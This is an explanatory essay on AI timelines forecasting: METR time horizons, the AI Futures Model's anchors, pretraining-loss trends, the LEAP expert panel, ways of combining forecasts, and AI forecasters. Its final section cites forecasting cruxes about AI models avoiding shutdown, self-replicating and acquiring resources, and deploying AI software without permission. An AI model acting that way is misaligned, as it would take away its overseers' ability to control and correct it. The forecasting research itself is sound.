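A constant gap between tests and real work would push back a forecast's date without invalidating the forecast. If the horizon on real work is an eighth of the horizon measured on tests, the milestone comes three doublings later, or nine to 21 months at the rates above. A growing gap would be worse because the forecast's growth rate would be wrong. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a growing gap in records of work inside OpenAI, where the 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph implied. These records cover only five months at one company, but they measure the work that the forecasts are about.

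### Exponential growth or faster

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* used METR's data in one of its two methods. It gave substantial weight to a curve steeper than an exponential, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about this curve.

The difficulty is that the doubling times add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the whole infinite series takes:

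4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, however long it is today. The next table shows how this affects a milestone set at a one-month horizon, starting from 15 minutes (roughly the best 80 percent horizon in early 2025) or from 15 seconds.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
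|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |

Assuming today's AI is sixty times less capable delays the milestone by 27 months on the exponential curve but only eight months on the steeper one, so the forecast depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measurements. titotal also argued that several quite different curves fit METR's few points about equally well, and that the team had not justified its choice among them.

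Eli Lifland replied for the team that there are reasons to expect the curve to steepen. An AI that can do every task a human can, however long, has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland accepted some of titotal's specific corrections but still thought the model worth using. One error was in a graph the team had published to illustrate its forecast. The steepening line drawn beyond METR's data did not match the model's curves, which made the forecast look better supported than it was.

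Lifland's first argument shows that the curve must steepen at some point if AI is ever to match humans at tasks of every length, but not that the steepening has begun or that it proceeds at 10 percent per doubling. The team's next version, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original, largely because the team now expected less help from AI in research before that point.

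### The AI Futures Model of August 2026

The December version still relied on the time horizon. The AI Futures Project revised that version in August 2026 because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. The new version finds the milestone in three ways, which the team also calls anchors.

All three feed into the same model, which tracks effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in methods). An anchor determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the rest of the model projects when the leading company will have that much, accounting for AI's help with research along the way.

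| Anchor | What the team extrapolates | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding tasks | Easiest to measure | Finishing level unknown, and the curve's shape matters a great deal |
| Coding uplift | Speed-up of software engineers | Clearer finishing level, and growth closer to exponential | Hard to measure |
| Revenue | Yearly sales of the leading AI developer | Companies record it | Depends on prices, competition and how much computing power goes to customers |

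The revenue anchor is based on a past trend in which revenue grew tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The team expects revenue growth to slow, and uses a current rate of five to seven times a year. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post trusted this anchor least. One pointed out that suppliers finance part of the industry's sales, and another that competition could hold revenue down however capable the models become.

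Each forecaster weights the three anchors, and the model mixes the resulting distributions in those proportions. All the forecasters give coding uplift the most weight, with Kokotajlo giving it 49.9 percent. The team thinks the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is much less uncertain than the equivalent time horizon. It also finds that uplift's growth with effective compute is closer to exponential, so the disputed steepening matters less.

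The team also offers a simple version of the uplift method that needs no computer. It tracks uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the part above one, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder:

(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19  
log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings  
4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

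| Uplift today | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time to uplift of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6.57 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 8.89 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |

The figures 1.04 and 1.2 span the result of a METR study that METR thinks came out too low, and 4 is the average in an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026. Even this wide disagreement about the present moves the date by only about two and a half years. Raising the finishing level from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, has a smaller effect, adding under four months. The doubling time has a much larger effect because it multiplies everything else. If it were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's date would move from 2028 to early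 2030.

The doubling time is also the input with the weakest evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings at about two months each. Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was unusually good for its date, and correcting for this gives the 3.5 months in the table. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who think growth is slower.

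The team recognises that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but notes that a steady bias wouldn't change the doubling time much. For instance, if people always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles as often as the true gain. However, the earlier survey's figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later survey's is a geometric mean. Part of the apparent growth could come from this change, and two data points aren't enough to tell how much.

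Some evidence for a present uplift near 2 doesn't depend on opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR (2026) converted this into research output with a standard economic formula, output = code^β × (other work)^(1 − β), where β is the share of working time spent on coding. With eight times the code and no gain elsewhere, output rises by a factor of 8^β, which is 2 if coding takes a third of the time and 1.5 if it takes a fifth. The formula assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old, which is doubtful if AI makes it easy to write code nobody badly needs.

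A reader also questioned whether uplift can indicate an Automated Coder. An AI that makes every engineer thirty times faster may still produce nothing without an engineer, in which case the company would keep its engineers. Someone replied for the team that AI is taking over coding work gradually, so uplift shows how close it is to doing all of it. That is plausible unless some small, essential part of the job still needs a human. The full model rules out any part staying human permanently, because it assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task.

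With the uplift anchor alone, Kokotajlo's settings in the full model give a median of October 2027. That is seven months earlier than the simple calculation, despite the full model's higher finishing level, because the full model's doubling time shortens as AI takes over more tasks and research speeds up. A steepening curve therefore still matters, though much less than in the *AI 2027* model. The range is wide, with a 10 percent chance by November 2026 and a 90 percent chance by May 2031.

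Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between three separate forecasts would be, because the anchors share one projection of effective compute and the same people chose the inputs. The team concedes that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple version before choosing the uplift inputs. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa built a model with a similar general design but only eight parameters, and got 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. That is a stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, which explains part of the difference in dates.

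The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster on the August update, lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, mainly to allow for unnoticed mistakes. Lifland made a similar correction to the *AI 2027* model, moving its median for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date was more accurate. All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make them later.

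### Has the trend broken?

Every extrapolation assumes that the recent growth rate is the right one to extend. In November 2026, OpenAI released data that tests this assumption. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

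On OpenAI's own code, which was not in the models' training data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one.

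Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, and there are only 13 models, but a sevenfold change is too large to dismiss for that reason. The change could partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss. The blogger thezvi reports two such concerns in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The first is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the score, but this happened in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. The second is that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact.

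Even if the break is real, it may not last. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. The flat stretch in the data fits this account, since GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Averaging the flat years and the catch-up together gives a steadier rate than either line.

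OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. A sudden fall in loss is therefore about as likely if OpenAI was catching up as if AI had begun to speed up its own development, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. Later models will provide better evidence for distinguishing the two explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the loss should keep falling quickly or fall even faster.

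The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902), but they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than both (0.876) but scored 137, well below o3. Someone who extrapolated the loss in 2024 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

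Measures of capability changed pace at a different time. Epoch AI compared curves of several shapes on four measures and found that three had accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Two straight lines fitted those three best, which suggests that progress sped up once rather than continually. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

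*nostalgebraist's Shortform* adds that the change in 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025. If each company doubled its pace once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, progress in the industry's best models hasn't become four times faster, and the second change needn't mean that AI is accelerating its own development. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, as summarised in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also finds progress about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, but attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research.

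A doubling time measured in 2026 should already reflect a one-time doubling of pace, so applying it again in the uplift calculation would count it twice. If AI's own contribution caused the change, the current doubling time is five months, but the next doublings should come sooner.

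## Collect and combine expert judgement

The AI Futures Model depends on inputs that a handful of people chose. A forecaster who wants a broader view can ask more people, but then has to decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to combine their answers.

### How wording changes the answer

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and for them the 50% date was 2116.

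An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. Yet the answers were 69 years apart, at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain why. Opinions were also changing quickly. A year earlier, the answers to the same two questions had been 2060 and 2164.

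The format of the answer also affects forecasts. People who state a probability for a given year tend to imply later dates than people who state a year for a given probability. The effect of format is far larger for very small risks. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

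### Whom to ask

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It sends the same people five or six questions about once a month, and plans to do so for at least three years, to track how their views change and score their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also answer the same questions.

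It isn't obvious whether to prefer forecasts from experts on the subject or from superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 2022 tournament's near-term questions.

Experts who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on LEAP's lists joined, and only about one in thirty of those listed for industry. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14 percent of those invited but 28 percent of respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited but 8 percent of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight, the main results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for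 unrecorded traits, such as a stronger interest in AI among those who joined.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. LEAP also pays prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honesty. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70 percent chance and reports a probability p. The expected Brier score is:

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

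This is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.7. Reporting 100 percent would raise it to 0.30. The prizes can't do much for a forecast about 2050, because nobody can score it for decades.

Forecasts of fast progress help company leaders raise money and recruit, though these leaders also see models that outsiders don't. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, compares the panel's forecasts with those of several company leaders. In August 2025, Elon Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, whereas the median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent.

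The panel shows no such gap between industry employees and everyone else. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is reassuring about employees' incentives, but only 20 of the industry respondents worked at one of the five leading companies, too few to reveal much about opinion inside those companies.

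### What the panel expects

LEAP's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
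- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it does. The median expert answered 80 percent and 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80 percent and 2047. A footnote describes the milestone differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

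The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. For someone who holds both median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. The same person gives AGI a 20 percent chance by 2039, well above Davidson's base rate but well below the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

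To measure how views had changed since 2025, the institute repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040. The question used statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table shows how answers changed among people who responded both times, along with the new forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success.

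| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean impact level by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Mean impact level by 2040, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

These averages don't show that individual forecasts moved in both directions. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one level.

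When the survey opened, the best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the other two medians.

The experts' two median forecasts of the horizon are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's original trend. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours by the end of 2030 takes only 1.2 doublings over four years, or about 39 months each. Taken together, the forecasts imply that progress would slow to less than a fifth of its pace as soon as the year ended. The medians may come from different people, and some may have expected METR to run out of hard tasks, which could explain the mismatch.

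Earlier waves of the survey also underestimated the pace of progress. In the fourth, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was less dramatic than the scores suggest. Even so, AI reached within weeks a score that the median expert had expected to take five years.

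In two later waves, forecasts were conditional on how fast AI progresses by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2 percent chance under slow progress, and 10 percent under rapid progress, that by 2100 AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely, and the median expert gives a 62 percent chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050.

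The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 percent recently, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That is a modest effect, given that machines would have outperformed people for twenty years in this scenario. It suggests that much of the panel shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions and the physical world will limit the effects of even very capable AI. The median expert still gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent.

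### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's most quoted early result was wrong as first published. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. The panellists had actually predicted what percentage of the panel at the end of 2030 would choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of events.

The institute had announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yarrow Bouchard, a forum member, objected that a vote share isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. After titotal pressed the same point with the institute, it corrected the paper and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid".

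Two experts with very different views of AI could give that answer:

- One gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance, and expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 4 percent if it doesn't: 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 4 = 23 percent.
- The other gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance, but expects 20 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't happen: 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23 percent.

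At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23 percent measures. The institute defended asking about the panel's verdict because it can score the answer in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". titotal suggested asking panellists for both their own probability and a prediction of the panel's verdict. That would take them little extra effort, and the institute could still score the prediction.

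Bouchard also thought the choices were skewed, because even the "slow" scenario had household robots unloading dishwashers and AI doing about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Bouchard put the chance of that much progress by 2030 below 1 in 1,000, but some panellists told the institute that AI had already reached that level.

The AGI question in wave 8 also depends on what panellists will say, but respondents did give a probability and a date for it. Their answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about colleagues, so someone who expects the panel to be slow to recognise AGI would give a later date than the one when they expect AGI to arrive.

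### Combine the forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give a milestone chances of 2, 20 and 50 percent of happening by 2030. These equal odds of 1 to 49, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. Four common methods of combining the forecasts give very different results.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2 + 20 + 50) ÷ 3 | 24% |
| Median | Middle value | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | ∛(1/49 × 1/4 × 1) = 1/5.8 | 15% |
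| The same, extremised | (1/5.8)^1.5 = 1/14 | 7% |

The median does not depend on how extreme the outer forecasts are, which protects it from careless answers. LEAP mostly uses medians, and Murphy and colleagues note that medians perform well across many kinds of question. For answers that must add up to 100 percent, LEAP uses the mean.

The geometric mean of odds fits Bayes' rule better. If new evidence triples each forecaster's odds, it also triples the group's, which isn't true of the mean probability. But one overconfident forecaster can dominate the result. If the first forecaster said 0.1 percent instead of 2, the geometric mean would drop from 15 to 6 percent, while the median would stay at 20.

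Extremising pushes the group's odds further from even by raising them to a power greater than 1, here 1.5. The reason is that each forecaster may know something the others don't, and would be more confident after hearing what the others know. The right power therefore depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

Extremising can also move a group's AGI forecast in the wrong direction, because the usual formula moves it away from 50 percent rather than away from the experts' starting point. Suppose three experts start from Davidson's 4.6 percent for AGI by 2036, and each ends at 15 percent after finding evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. If they all read the same METR graph, the group's forecast should stay at 15 percent. If each found independent evidence, the three ratios multiply and the forecast should rise to about 70 percent. The usual formula would lower it from 15 percent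 to 7 percent.

A forecaster can fit the size of the correction to past results when many questions have already resolved, but nobody can do this for forecasts of AGI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, reports that a correction of this kind improved AI systems' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

Experts who defer to one another create the opposite problem, because the group counts the same evidence several times. If the forecaster at 2 percent defers to the most confident colleague and adopts their 50 percent, the median jumps from 20 to 50 percent even though no one has learned anything about AI. LEAP publishes its results between waves, so its panellists can see what their colleagues think before they answer again. Discussion can still improve forecasts when people exchange reasons. A sensible procedure is to record each person's estimate before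 they see anyone else's and again after they talk, and to keep both.

### Ask an AI forecaster

A forecaster can now add AI systems to the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on questions generated from data series, such as share prices, and on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish the best systems from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

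LEAP's panellists forecast the year in which AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). AI reached parity well before any of those dates, though parity falls short of beating the score.

In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. The institute concedes that adjusting for the difficulty of later questions becomes less reliable each year. Good Judgment also argues that many "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World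 Cup, mainly require looking up data.

The most serious criticism is that models may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows participants the current market price, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Such a model adds almost nothing to a panel that already consults the market.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how common this problem is. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price their makers had seen, and none was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. The two that came closest to beating the price were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters had seen the price too, so copying isn't a reason to dismiss the parity between them.

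A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thinks the benchmark is unfair to AI because it compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

Live contests avoid relying on outdated human scores. Metaculus (2026) runs FutureEval, in which a team of the best AI systems (bots) competes on new questions against Pros, forecasters with excellent records on the site. The Pros can discuss each question and see one another's forecasts, but the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The score for each question is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), using the probabilities given to the outcome that occurred. These scores are averaged over all questions, and a negative average means the Pros won.

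| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In spring 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. A year later the difference was about 1 percent, too small to distinguish from luck over 99 questions. This undercuts Good Judgment's argument that Pros had won every Metaculus contest by a large margin. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI models would pass the Pros in mid-2027.

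AI systems then took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended on September 5, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen warns in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict tests. Still, this result and the spring one together make it hard to argue that skilled humans have a clear lead on questions that resolve within months.

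AI systems do worse on conditional questions, such as how rapid AI progress would change the risk of catastrophe, than on ordinary ones. The institute found a significant gap about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared. Specialists interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

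## Choose early indicators on which rival views disagree

Nobody can score a panel's forecasts for the year 2100 in time to learn from them. As Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), good proxies for such distant outcomes are also hard to find. The usual substitute is an early indicator, something observable in the next few years that bears on the longer forecast. Forecasters should choose the indicator and write down what each result would mean before anyone knows the result, because afterwards each side can usually explain whatever happened.

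### How far an indicator should move one person

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, rate an indicator by how much a person should expect it to change their forecast. In one example, a person gives a 25 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or a collapse in which, for a million years, fewer than a million people remain or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

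The person names a crux with a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, their risk estimate falls to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates must average to the present one, and they do:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0 percent

The expected shift counts the size of each move and ignores its direction:

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 3.76 + 3.76 = 7.5 percentage points

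The expected fall and the expected rise are equal because anyone who expects the news to raise their forecast on balance should have raised it already. One sceptic in the study noticed that their own forecast broke this rule. Without being asked, they had put a 50 percent chance on changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They then raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.000001 percent to 0.00001 percent.

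In a second example, a sceptic starts at 1 percent and names a crux that also has a 20 percent chance of happening. Their estimate rises to 3.37 percent if it happens and falls to 0.41 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, these estimates average 1.0 percent, and the expected shift is 0.95 percentage points. By this measure the sceptic's crux is only an eighth as good as the first, but someone who starts at 1 percent can't shift by many points on average, and tripling their estimate of the risk of catastrophe is still a large change of mind.

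Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use logarithms. Write U for the ultimate question (catastrophe by 2100) and C for the crux. The distance between a new probability q and an old one p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = q log₁₀(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log₁₀((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

If q is right, this is how much better a forecaster should expect to score with q than with p under the logarithmic rule. The value of information is the average of this distance over the two results:

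VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C)‖P(U))

The study also expresses each crux's value as a share of the highest possible value, which would come from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

| | Person at 25% | Person at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Value of asking the oracle | 0.244 | 0.024 |
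| Share of the maximum | 5% | 9.5% |

The sceptic's crux is nearly twice as informative as the other side's, relative to the most each side could learn. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these numbers to match the best crux of the median participant on each side of their study.

An alarming event can have a low value of information because it is so unlikely. The median sceptic in the study would have raised their estimate from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave this a 0.25 percent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. They are worth listing in advance, but a forecaster who watches only for red flags will probably see none for years and learn very little from their absence.

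### How far it should bring two people together

A crux that moves one person may leave their opponent unmoved. The value of discrimination measures how much an indicator should reduce the disagreement between two people, a and b:

D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)  
VOD = D now − expected D once the crux has resolved

Calculating the expected value requires a single probability for the crux, so the study combines the pair's probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the two should end up closer together, and a negative result means further apart.

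In an invented example, Alice is 99 percent sure that AGI is coming and Bob is 99 percent sure that it isn't. Alice gives a 60 percent chance of doom and Bob gives 1 percent, but Bob would also say 60 percent if AGI arrived. Learning whether it arrives should reduce their disagreement by 40 percent, from 1.28 to about 0.77. The reductions for real pairs were much smaller.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned researchers

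The study, held in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent.

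Over eight weeks, the two sides debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four that had been developed more carefully.

The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after GPT-4's release.

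The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The table shows the pair for whom this crux had the median effect, using the study's aliases.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 0.493 |
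| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent, which combine to 22 percent. Expected disagreement is therefore 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401 = 0.466, about 5 percent less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a reduction of 1.2 of the 22.7 points, but weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 1.0 point.

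The table also shows that the reduction comes from Yael and Blake assigning different probabilities to the crux. The expected gap is still 22.7 points using Yael's probability and 20.9 using Blake's. If both had given the crux the same probability, the expected gap in points would not have changed. A shared crux therefore has to be something that matters to both sides and that they forecast differently.

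A positive finding on this crux would drive Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more worried. If 2030 arrived without the finding, their views would move closer because Yael would become a little less worried. Even so, this question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The runner-up, whether AI would write and deploy better AI software without permission, was best for seven.

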